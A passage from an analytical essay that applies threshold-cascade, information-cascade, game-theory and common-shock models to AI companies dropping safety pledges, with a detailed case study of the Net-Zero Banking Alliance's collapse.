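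The same adjustment changes the result for the six companies. Suppose E counts D double because they compete for the same customers. When D leaves, E sees 20 out of 110 gone, or about 18%. This is over its 15% threshold, so E leaves too, and the other four follow, even though no threshold has changed. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) therefore fairly criticizes people who model cascades for putting assumptions about the network into the theory instead of discovering them with it. Anyone who assigns weights to real AI companies is guessing, and the guess can determine whether the model predicts a cascade.

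Members of a crowd can see one another, but a company can break its pledge in secret. Other companies won't count a breach they don't know about, so secrecy may delay a cascade. If a leak then reveals three secret breaches at once, the perceived total could pass several companies' thresholds in a day. A company may also mistake a rival's harmless rewording of its pledge for an exit. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), Lustick and Miodownik tested Kuran's theory in computer simulations. They could produce his cascades after refining the model, and found that the likelihood of a cascade depended on how much of the whole system each actor could see.

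Finally, leaving may become less attractive once most others have gone. Granovetter compared this to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar town, where a diner might avoid an empty one because it seems bad and a packed one because the wait is long. His basic model excludes such cases because it assumes that once enough people have joined to persuade someone to join, further joiners will not change that person's mind. A company might want to leave when a third of its rivals have left, but have a commercial reason to stay when all of them have, if being the only careful supplier is a large enough advantage.

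### Whether anyone can observe a threshold

The main objection to this account is that nobody can observe a threshold. If E leaves after D, one can say that E's threshold was 10% or less, and if E stays, that it was higher. Some set of thresholds will fit almost any sequence of exits, so the fit alone explains nothing. Granovetter himself called it "tautological" to infer thresholds from the order in which people act.

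To get round this, he suggested estimating how thresholds depend on people's characteristics in some groups, then using those estimates to predict what other groups will do. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He fitted equations to 18 of the villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. When women's characteristics accounted for less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than ordinary regression. When they accounted for more than half, it did much better, and many of its predictions were close to perfect. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices.

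There is only one AI industry, with about a dozen companies that matter, so researchers can't compare many similar cases as they could with villages. Banks and law firms have also made and dropped pledges, but thresholds depend on the situation. A bank's willingness to leave a climate alliance may be a poor guide to an AI company's willingness to drop a promise to pause.

Experiments can be repeated, unlike historical events. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes one in which researchers divided 194 people among ten online communities and tested whether a committed minority could change the behaviour of the rest. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, a commentary, reports that minorities of about 25% consistently overturned an established convention, while smaller ones generally failed. It also describes the dispute over how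 far the result generalises. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but not that a safety pledge is secure until a quarter of its signatories have left, because the committed minority never wavered and the other participants mainly needed to agree on something.

The better reply to the objection is that the threshold model still rules out some outcomes if one makes a few guesses beforehand. Before any company leaves, an observer could rank them all by how much the pledge burdens them and how many of their staff would object to dropping it. The companies with the heaviest burden and the fewest objectors should leave first, unless outside pressure singles out another. Six companies can leave in 720 orders, so getting the whole sequence right by luck would be very unlikely. Correctly naming only the first to leave would be weak evidence, since a random guess has a one in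 six chance of being right.

In the model, each exit adds to the pressure on the remaining companies, so exits should cluster after a large company leaves and speed up where several thresholds are close together, rather than simply peaking just after an outside event and then tailing off. Evenly spaced thresholds would produce a steadier pace, so a cascade need not accelerate throughout.

The effect of a holdout may be the most useful test. In the version where E's threshold is 10%, D's exit leads all the other companies to leave. If F refuses to leave under any circumstances, D and E still go, which brings the total to 20%. C needs 25%, so it stays, and so do B and A. F, with a weight of 5, has kept companies with a combined weight of 75 in the pledge. If A were the holdout instead, the other five would still leave. A holdout should therefore protect the companies that would have left after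 it, and make no difference to those that would have left before it.

If companies are not responding to one another, a holdout should not affect what the others do. Granovetter considered his model effectively falsified wherever most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people then act regardless of what others do. He borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people along a street all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts because they are reacting to the rain rather than to each other. Granovetter added that a few of them probably do look around first.

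## Three other explanations for a run of reversals

Several AI companies might drop a pledge in the same month because each is responding to the same outside event, as Weber's pedestrians all open their umbrellas when it rains. A company might also take a rival's exit as evidence that the pledge was a mistake, or find that it loses too much business by keeping the pledge. To an outsider, any of these could look just like a threshold cascade.

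### Information cascades

In an information cascade, each company copies earlier ones because their choices seem more informative than its own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can lead rational people to ignore what they know. Social pressure plays no part in their model, because nobody gains or loses by being in the majority.

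People in the model choose in a fixed order whether to adopt some behaviour, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each has a private piece of evidence, or signal, that points the right way with probability p, which is greater than one half. They can see what earlier people did but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose the people are AI companies and the behaviour is dropping a promise to pause. Each company's signal is its internal analysis of whether the promise does any good, and these analyses are right 60% of the time.

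The first company follows its own analysis. If it drops the promise, the second company can infer that the first one's analysis favoured dropping it. If the second company's analysis points the same way, it drops the promise too. If not, the two analyses cancel out and the second company tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two companies have dropped the promise and it is the third company's turn. The first exit multiplies the odds that dropping is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The second exit is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. The second company would have followed the first with probability 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 if dropping was right, and 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7 if it was wrong. Its exit therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or 8/7. Together the two exits make the odds 12 to 7, a 63% chance that dropping is right.

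If the third company's own analysis favours keeping the promise, the odds fall to 8 to 7, or 53%, which still favours dropping it. The company therefore drops the promise whatever its analysis shows. The fourth company learns nothing from this decision, so it is in the same position as the third. It drops the promise too, as do all the later companies, and the whole industry ends up relying on one company's analysis and partial information about another's.

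A cascade can also run the other way, with every company keeping the promise because the first two did. After two companies have moved, the probability that a correct cascade has formed is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of a wrong one is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. In the remaining 0.24 of cases the two companies made opposite choices, so the third company learns nothing from them and starts afresh. The same probabilities then apply to the next pair. In the long run the share of cascades that are wrong is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.48), or 37%. For any p, the probability of ending up in a correct one is

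p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

At p = 0.6 this gives 63%, so a company late in the sequence does only three percentage points better than if it had ignored everyone else. If a hundred companies had pooled their analyses and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time. Six companies would have been right only 68% of the time, so a cascade wastes less information in an industry as small as frontier AI because there are fewer analyses to pool.

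### How little it takes to break one

The last company to join a long information cascade is no more confident than the third. Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded that a public signal can break a cascade of any length, even if the signal is slightly less informative than one person's private signal.

Suppose in the example that fifty companies have dropped the promise and a university then publishes a study, about as reliable as one company's analysis, that favours keeping it. The study lowers the chance that dropping is right from 63% to 53%. The next company's own analysis now affects its decision again, since it would move the chance up to 63% or down to 43%. If that analysis favours keeping the promise, the company keeps it, and the company after that has a reason to reconsider. The study therefore makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one.

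The 1992 paper describes a real reversal in a New Mexico village. A hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. This fits the model, but villagers who simply tried the corn and disliked it might have behaved the same way without a cascade.

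People may reverse course even without new evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, gives an example in which there is a 5% chance that the right choice has changed since a cascade began. Nobody knows whether it has, so the next person goes back to relying on private evidence. The crowd then has a more than 9% chance of reversing its behaviour, so it will sometimes reverse when the right choice hasn't changed.

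Threshold cascades are much harder to undo, because they become more stable as more companies leave. If a company was worried about standing alone, one favourable study would not persuade it to rejoin a pledge that all its rivals had dropped.

### Who moves first

The 1992 model fixes the order in which people choose, but the survey also covers models in which people can wait. Waiting lets them learn from others but reduces their payoff, and the best-informed person has the least to learn. In Zhang's model, one of these, everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then the others immediately make the same choice. A long lull is followed by a rush, and everyone's choice is based on one person's signal.

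A slight advantage in knowledge is enough to lead in this way. If everyone knows that the first mover's signal is a little more accurate than their own, the second person defers to it at once. The survey notes that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones. Among AI companies, the exit of a developer with a strong reputation for safety research would probably influence others more than the exit of one that had never seemed to take its pledge seriously.

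A holdout can break a cascade for the same reason. If the first company drops the promise and the second keeps it, their choices cancel out and the third uses its own judgement. It is harder to explain why a company would keep the promise after many others have dropped it. In a model by Callander and Hörner, someone may go against the majority because they know more, like a local who avoids a restaurant full of tourists, in which case later people are right to follow the minority.

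### What experiments have found

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the classic laboratory test. Participants had to work out which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately drew one ball and then announced a guess to the group. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds.

Expertise doesn't seem to make people immune. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites experiments in which professional investors at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes instead of their own signals. It also describes a study in which researchers ran several independent copies of an online music market. Each offered the same songs, but their popularity rankings were only weakly correlated across markets, as one would expect if a few early downloads had a large effect on what became a hit.

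*Social learning with partial and aggregate information* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants could see how many earlier players had invested but not how many had declined to. Cascades of investment were rarer than the theory predicts, and cascades of not investing occurred although the theory predicts none. AI companies are in a similar position, because a rival's exit makes the news, while a board that considers leaving and decides against it usually tells nobody.

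An information cascade is also hard to recognise from behaviour alone. Members of a group can act alike even though each would still change course given strong enough private evidence. Researchers call this a herd rather than a cascade. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, told the two apart by eliciting participants' beliefs, which is possible only in a laboratory.

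### How well the model fits AI companies

The model works best for yes-or-no choices. When people can choose from a continuous range, their actions usually reflect small differences in their evidence, and those who choose later can learn from them. Leaving an alliance is a yes-or-no choice, but a company can rewrite a safety framework by degrees. A developer that only slightly relaxes its tests has revealed that its evidence was mixed, so the model fits withdrawals better than rewrites.

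AI companies also give reasons for what they do, and their staff talk to one another and change jobs. If every company could see all the others' evidence, cascades on the wrong choice would eventually disappear. But partial sharing isn't enough. In one version of the model in the survey, each person also sees the private signal of the person just before them, and wrong cascades can still last forever.

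A company learns less from a rival's choice if the rival wants different things. A vegetarian can learn more from another vegetarian's choice of restaurant than from a meat-eater's. Likewise, if a company that depends on military contracts drops a limit on military use, a company with no such contracts learns little about whether it should do the same.

When one company abandons a pledge, the others may be most likely to learn how outsiders react. If the first company to leave loses no customers or staff, the rest can see that leaving does a company little harm. But once they have all left, nobody finds out how well keeping the pledge would have worked. The survey describes a model with the same problem, in which people can see how earlier choices turned out but may still settle for a decent option without ever trying a better one.

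Finally, in the basic model nobody's payoff depends on what others choose. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if a choice becomes even slightly more rewarding as more people make it, the second person copies the first regardless of the evidence, and so does everyone after that. Among competing companies, the effect of others' choices on a company's profits may be large.

### Competition: two games

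A company can drop a pledge because keeping it loses money, even if the company has learned nothing from its rivals and doesn't fear criticism. The two tables below use invented payoffs to show how this can happen in two ways. Each number is what "our company" gets, and its rival faces the same choice.

| Game 1 | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Our company keeps it | 3 | 0 |
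| Our company drops it | 4 | 1 |

In this game, dropping the pledge raises a company's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore drop it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance from the rival doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival would keep the pledge would still do better by dropping it.

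| Game 2 | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Our company keeps it | 3 | 0 |
| Our company drops it | 2 | 1 |

The only change is that a lone defector now gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its best researchers would resign. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. If the rival keeps the pledge with probability q, keeping it is worth 3q to our company and dropping it is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Keeping the pledge is therefore better whenever q is above 50%. The pledge can last indefinitely if the companies trust each other, but a rumour that lowers q from 60% to 40% would be enough to end it.

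Trust is harder to maintain among several companies. If our company has five rivals and a single defection would spoil the pledge for everyone else, it needs to be more than 50% sure that all five will keep it. If their decisions are independent, each must be at least about 87% likely to keep it, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. If the pledge still holds after one or two defections but not three, the company has something close to a threshold, and a run of exits in Game 2 can be a threshold cascade that works through profits instead of reputation.

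Companies may keep the pledge in Game 1 if they play it repeatedly. Suppose that each keeps the pledge until the other drops it, and then never keeps it again. A company that drops the pledge gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a company that keeps it gets 3 every round. If a company values each round at a fraction d of the round before, keeping is worth 3/(1 − d) and dropping is worth 4 + d/(1 − d), so keeping is worth more if d is more than one third. This works only if companies notice defections quickly and expect many more rounds. A developer that thinks the next two years will settle who leads the industry may not expect many.

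### Which game frontier developers are in

The answer depends on what a company promised. A company benefits from testing its products and guarding its trade secrets whatever its rivals do, so the difficult case is a promise to slow down or pause.

Executives who say they would slow down if everyone else did could be in either game. In both games, each company gets 3 if both keep the pledge and 1 if both drop it, so both companies would prefer a rule that bound them both. The games differ in whether a company would slow down voluntarily if it were sure its rivals would, and executives have every reason to say they would even if they wouldn't.

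In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to answer the question with a model of three competing AI labs. The model covers the period between the arrival of an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Going more slowly gives safety research time to accumulate, which makes each later step less dangerous.

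A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning it. A year's head start on two evenly matched rivals raises that chance from one third to 55%.

Gan assumes that labs racing at full speed spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The timing and the risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their combined payoff, they would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. They would take 69 months to finish and have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe.

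The difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period, and a total of about 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it reduces this total by at least 0.0025, which is just the cost of waiting. A racing lab wants a reduction of at least

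Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The strength of the contest, κ, is 0.075, and the prize's share of everything at stake, π, is one half. The first term is 0.0075, three times the discount rate, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The second term, 0.075, reflects the lab's chance of taking the prize from the other two. The terms sum to about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

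This is why a voluntary pledge on speed fails in the model. If all three labs promised to go at the slow pace, another month of delay would reduce the danger by only about 0.0025, far too little to stop a lab from speeding up when doing so could win it the prize. Each lab would break its promise even if it trusted the others, which puts the labs in Game 1.

One lab's restraint still does some good. If only one of the three slows to 0.06%, the other two slow down too, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Gan notes that the rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize, and that if the prize were smaller, they could respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

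The race slows to the safer pace if a common rule binds every lab, or if all the labs publish their capability research immediately, so that none can get ahead and each bears the full danger its work creates. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Requiring more safety research helps less because the labs respond by racing harder. With 25% of computing power going to safety, the chance of catastrophe is still 54%, compared with 4% when the labs devote the same share to safety under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which requires audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

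The model shows what follows if the prize is large and depends heavily on speed, but it doesn't show that either condition holds. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. The result also depends on the assumed danger. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, racing labs require about 7 times as much safety for a month's delay as the common rule does, instead of 33 times. Below about 12%, the calculation no longer works, because labs would race faster than Gan assumes even with no prize.

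A more serious limitation is that each lab picks one research share and sticks to it. It can't promise to go slowly as long as its rivals do and speed up if they cheat, a strategy that could make the pledge hold in the repeated version of Game 1. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and slowing down is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities.

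A promise to pause therefore probably puts developers in Game 1 as long as the danger seems remote or they can't check on one another. Clear evidence of danger and good monitoring would move them towards Game 2. Anthropic gave a competitive reason for changing its policy, and a later section covers whether its conduct supports that reason.

If competition explains the reversals, companies should abandon a promise when keeping it starts to put them at a disadvantage, for example when a model reaches a dangerous capability or a rival catches up. A company that leaves for this reason is then likely to train or release models it would otherwise have delayed. If it carries on exactly as before, competition probably wasn't the reason.

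### Common shocks

A common shock is an outside event to which many companies respond separately. A court ruling is a simple example. Suppose that six companies have signed a joint pledge to delay dangerous models, and a court decides that such agreements break competition law. Each company's lawyers advise it to leave, and each takes the advice without asking what the others are doing. They still don't leave on the same day, because some companies take longer to make decisions. All the details here are invented:

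| Company | How it decides | Weeks from ruling to exit |
|---|---|---|
| D | The founder decides alone | 1 |
| E | Monthly board meeting | 4 |
| F | Monthly board meeting | 5 |
| C | Board meeting after a second legal opinion | 6 |
| B | Quarterly board meeting | 9 |
| A | Quarterly board meeting after consulting staff | 14 |

The companies leave in the order D, E, F, C, B, A, as they did in the previous section when E's lower threshold set off a cascade. One small company goes first, three more follow in quick succession, and the largest is last. The other five would have left on the same dates even if D had ignored the ruling, although a newspaper would very likely describe the sequence as a domino effect.

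An election can do the same thing more slowly. If a new government dislikes the pledge, companies that depend on it for contracts or permits have reason to leave at once, while others may wait until officials start to criticise them by name. If the pressure grows month by month, companies leave one at a time as it exceeds what each can tolerate. Each company's threshold is then a level of government hostility rather than a number of companies that have already left.

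The best way to detect a common shock is to look at companies it didn't reach. For example, an election in one country might threaten three of the six signatories. If only those three leave, the election can explain their departures without any influence among them. If the other three leave as well, the election can't be the whole explanation, unless they expected to be threatened next.

It also helps to check whether companies return when the pressure ends. If a higher court overturns the ruling, some of the companies that left only because of it should return. After a threshold cascade, they might stay away even with the original cause gone, because each would be reluctant to return alone.

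A shock and a cascade can occur together. In the previous section's example, a government forced out only company A, and the other companies then left because A had. So showing that an election came before the exits, or that the first company to leave blamed the election, doesn't rule out a cascade. To separate the two, one has to estimate how many companies would have left if each had known about the election but not about the other exits.

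### Telling the explanations apart

A cluster of exits is weak evidence of a cascade by itself, because a court ruling would also produce a cluster. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare information cascades with a model in which people learn from one another without ever ignoring their own evidence. In that model, decisions usually don't bunch together in time if more than two people are involved, so a burst of similar decisions does favour a cascade over that kind of learning.

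Board minutes from before the exit are better evidence, because they can show whether the board was thinking about its reputation ("we can't be the first to go") or learning from its rivals ("they must know something we don't").

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is at work. "Competition" covers both games except where the table specifies one.

| | Threshold cascade | Information cascade | Competition | Common shock |
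|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Exits cluster after a large company leaves or where thresholds are close together | A lull, then a rush once a well-informed company leaves | Exits come when the promise starts to cost business or a close rival gains ground | Exits follow the outside event, with delays that depend on each company's procedures |
| **Order** | Companies with a heavy burden and few internal objectors go first | The best-informed companies go first | Companies with the most to gain from speed go first | The companies most exposed to the event, or quickest to decide, go first |
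| **Private statements before exit** | "We want to leave, but not first" | "Our analysis favours staying, but the others probably know better" | "We would stay if our rivals were bound too" in either game; "we would stay if we trusted them" only in Game 2 | Discussion of the ruling or election, with little about other companies |
| **Conduct after exit** | The company stops work it did only for show, and won't return alone | The company acts as if the promise was a mistake, but may return if new evidence appears | The company trains or releases models sooner, and may still support a binding rule | The company may quietly continue the work, and can return if the event is reversed |
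| **Effect of a holdout** | Protects companies that would have left after it, but not those that would have left before | Can stop the run if it comes early or seems to know more than the others | None on whether rivals drop the pledge in Game 1; in Game 2 it can keep a close rival in | None |

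## The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a United Nations-backed group of banks that pledged to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. It began in April 2021, lost most of its biggest members between December 2024 and August 2025, and closed that October. Its collapse is probably the best-measured case of companies abandoning a shared pledge. The exit dates are known, the large members are publicly traded, and European regulators keep detailed records of bank loans, so researchers could estimate what the pledge cost the banks and whether it changed what they did.

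### What the banks had promised

The alliance started with 43 banks that held $29 trillion in assets, according to *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency for banks* (Iyer and Tan, 2025). By October 2024, UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance, listed 145 members in 44 countries. They held $74 trillion, or 41% of the world's banking assets.

Each bank had 18 months from joining to set targets for 2030 or sooner in the sectors it considered most important, such as oil or power generation. It also had to publish a plan for meeting them. Each signatory set its own terms, as under the Seoul commitments. *Business as usual*, a European Central Bank working paper by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, notes that banks also reported their own progress and that it wasn't clear whether they faced any sanction for falling short.

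Members disagreed about whether the alliance's rules were too strict or too lax. In September 2022, American banks threatened to leave over the legal risk of tough targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. GLS, a German founding member, left the following year because it thought the alliance demanded too little, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.

### Eight months of exits

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, and the other five of the six biggest American banks followed within 32 days. The dates below come from Samriddhi's *Dropouts* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025), ESG Dive (2025), and Iyer and Tan.

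| Date | Banks that left |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| About two weeks later | Wells Fargo |
| 31 December | Citigroup, Bank of America |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January | JPMorgan Chase |
| By the end of January | Canada's six largest banks |
| By early April | Australia's Macquarie and five Japanese banks |
| July | HSBC |
| Early August | Barclays, UBS |

In mid-August the alliance still had 125 members, but they held only $41 trillion in assets, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Since October it had lost about 14% of its members and 45% of its assets.

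The alliance had tried to stop members from leaving by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 it stopped requiring that targets aim to limit warming to 1.5°C and let members aim for the Paris Agreement's looser upper limit instead, as reported in Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Members also no longer had to set targets for their capital-markets business, which involves helping clients sell bonds and shares, according to Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target*. BankTrack, a campaign group, criticised the alliance for removing a rule that banks must follow its guidance or explain why they hadn't.

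The exits paused after that and then resumed with HSBC, as Trade Treasury Payments' *The domino effect of departures* recounts. The concession had delayed them by about three months. Meanwhile Triodos, a sustainable lender and one of the alliance's more committed members, left because the concession had made the rules too weak.

### Threats from Republican officials

Republican state attorneys general argued that the alliance broke competition law, according to EHN's *US and Canadian banks exit net zero alliance, leaving questions for Europe*. The concern is that if rival banks agree to lend less to oil companies, those companies can't get a better offer elsewhere. ESG Today's *Barclays Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* reported that Republicans also warned financial firms in climate alliances that states might refuse to do business with them.

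Insurers had already faced similar pressure. Their net-zero alliance lost about half its members in 2023, and Munich Re cited "material antitrust risks" when it left, according to NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance, Critics Say Too Soon to Declare*. The equivalent group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest of them, left. It resumed work in February 2026 with weaker targets, according to Argus Media's *LNG shipments from Australia's Dampier rebound in June*.

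The two threats differ in what a bank must do to escape them. Competition law mainly restricts agreements between companies, so a bank worried about breaking it could leave the alliance and keep the same climate target on its own. A state that wants to punish banks for being unfriendly to oil can object to the target too. Leaving did not end the pressure. Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets* reports that in January 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, cited the banks' departures while threatening them over their environmental and social commitments. It adds that there is no consensus on whether such threats changed banks' minds. e-mc2's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis* notes that the American banks gave no official reasons for leaving.

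### What share prices show

If investors think that joining an alliance will cost a bank money, its shares should fall when it joins. Economists test this with an event study, which compares the shares' actual movement with what the rest of the market would lead one to expect. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (a + bM).

R is the bank's return that day, M is the market's, and a and b describe how the shares normally move with the market. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2, so the shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. If the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 1.4%, the abnormal return is −1.4 − 0.6 = −2%.

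In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, published in *Economics Letters*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found that founding members' share prices fell by an average of 2% when they joined. Share prices did not change significantly for banks that signed later or for banks that left. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem conclude that investors at first thought the pledge credible but costly, and stopped believing in it as the alliance weakened its governance and members left.

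The result for the founding banks is less reliable than their number suggests, because they all joined at the launch. Their signings are effectively one event, so any other bad news for large banks at that moment would be counted as a cost of the pledge. The later signings don't have this problem because they were spread over several years.

Oddly, the banks that left also gained nothing. If the pledge had made a bank 2% less valuable, dropping it should have restored some of that value. Perhaps investors no longer expected the pledge to cost anything. They may also have seen the exits coming. Share prices don't react to news that investors already expect, and JPMorgan's exit can't have surprised many people after five of the six American banks had left.

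Hartanto and colleagues studied the exits from December 2024 to August 2025 using data on 102 listed banks. Like Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, they found no abnormal return on average for the banks that left, although American leavers tended to do better than others. But the shares of remaining members fell on several of the exit dates.

This bears on whether one exit leads to another. In a threshold cascade, each exit makes staying less attractive, and here investors' valuations of the banks reflected that effect. A cascade can occur even if leaving doesn't raise a bank's value. If leavers break even and stayers lose a little value with each exit, a bank that was content to stay in December could reasonably want to leave by August.

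The falls don't prove that the exits made staying in the alliance more dangerous, though. When Goldman Sachs left, investors may have inferred that its lawyers took the Republican threats seriously, and marked down every bank exposed to the same threats. A speech by a hostile attorney general could have had the same effect. In that case the exits only revealed a danger that already existed. The effect also appeared on only some exit dates, and bank shares tend to rise and fall together, so a bad day for all banks can look like a reaction to one bank's exit.

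### Whether members had changed their lending

Members can leave an alliance more easily if they never wanted what it stood for. Sastry and colleagues tested how much the pledge had changed banks' lending, using the European Central Bank's records of loans by eurozone banks. The records cover nearly all business lending within the eurozone since 2018, and worldwide lending by sector since 2015.

Members cut lending to the sectors they targeted by about 20%, but non-members cut back about as much. To account for other causes, such as weaker demand for loans, the study made three comparisons at once: before and after a bank joined, targeted sectors and other sectors, and members and non-members. It found no detectable effect of joining. The estimates are precise enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that joining reduced lending to firms in targeted sectors by more than 2.6%.

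Members didn't charge polluting firms higher interest rates either, and they were slightly more likely than other banks to take on new clients in the targeted sectors. Many banks say they prefer to keep lending to polluters and push them to change, but firms that borrowed from members were no more likely than others to set climate targets. In an April 2024 version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues added that these firms hadn't reduced their verified emissions, and that members hadn't increased their financing of renewable power projects any faster than other banks.

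Membership did improve the banks' reputations. When a bank joined, its environmental and social rating from MSCI, which scores firms for investors, rose by an average of 0.6 points out of 10. The banks got credit for a promise that had not yet changed their business, as one would expect if many had joined to please an audience.

The alliance replied that it was too early to judge, which was reasonable because the study looked at a few years of lending under targets for 2030. Other researchers have found that banks with climate targets did reduce their syndicated lending (loans that several banks make together) to large polluters. Such loans are only about 15% of the lending in the European data, so both findings could be right. The study also covers eurozone banks, most of which stayed, so it provides no direct evidence about the American banks that left first.

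It also can't show what the banks' leaders privately wanted. They may have meant to change and found they had little power to do so. Lisa Sachs of Columbia University told Insurance Journal that financial institutions follow markets and don't create them. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025), based on a research project with interviews, argues instead that net-zero alliances never made much business sense and that the banks "didn't need much of a push" to leave.

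### What the banks did after leaving

Most of the banks that left said they would keep their own emissions targets, according to The Edge Singapore. Axios' *Why the implosion of a climate pact matters* raised the possibility of "greenhushing", in which a company keeps its climate policy but stops talking about it. If that is what the banks did, the collapse would have changed very little.

Environmental groups track how much money banks provide to fossil fuel companies each year. Adding up the figures for individual banks in their latest report, Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), gives these totals in billions of dollars:

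| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six American banks that left by 7 January 2025 | 176 | 230 | 252 | +10% |
| Five Canadian banks that left in January 2025 | 110 | 132 | 127 | −4% |
| Three Japanese banks that left by April 2025 (MUFG, Mizuho, SMBC) | 102 | 106 | 125 | +17% |
| Three American banks that took no part in the exits (Truist, PNC, US Bancorp) | 41 | 49 | 57 | +16% |

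The six American banks that left increased their fossil fuel financing by about 10% in the following year, close to the 8% rise for all 65 banks in the report. They had increased it by 30% the year before, when all six were members until at least December. Staying in the alliance didn't guarantee restraint. Among four banks that were still members in August 2025, financing that year rose by 20% at Deutsche Bank, 11% at ING and 6% at Santander, and fell by 28% at BNP Paribas.

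These figures count refinancing as well as new money, and one year is a short time in banking. Bloomberg data reported by Insurance Journal show that Wall Street's six biggest banks provided 25% less financing to fossil fuel projects in the first seven months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The two sources cover different periods and count financing differently, but neither source suggests that the pledge had been preventing a large amount of lending that went ahead once banks left.

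The banks' written policies weakened. Of 15 large North American banks in the campaigners' report, 12 no longer place any meaningful limit on oil and gas lending, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have dropped their commitments against funding coal and Arctic drilling, according to a summary in RRI's *Banking on Climate Chaos 2026* (2026). Hostility from oil-friendly states might explain these changes, as might the banks' desire for the business. Competition law doesn't readily explain them, since a bank's own lending rules involve no agreement with its rivals.

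The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, tracks 36 large banks worldwide. In *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), it reported that 95% of the banks' scores had not changed in a year, which is some evidence that banks had left the alliance but kept their policies. However, most of the banks that updated their policies weakened them, and some replaced words like "target" with words like "ambition". The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) found that the banks had reduced their ambition overall in the past three years and that some had cancelled commitments.

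Banks have continued green finance where it is profitable. Wall Street's biggest banks earned about $3.7 billion from climate-related loans and bonds in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion from oil, gas and coal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Notch Higher Fees From Green Bonds Than Fossil Fuel Debt* (2026). Banks would probably do this climate-related business even without a pledge.

### Why the exits spread

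The first wave of exits looks like the result of a common shock, because all six banks were based in the country where the threat was greatest and all left between the election and the inauguration. But a threshold cascade could also have produced this sequence, in which the largest bank left last. Without knowing the banks' reasons or seeing their board papers, nobody can distinguish between the two explanations for those 32 days.

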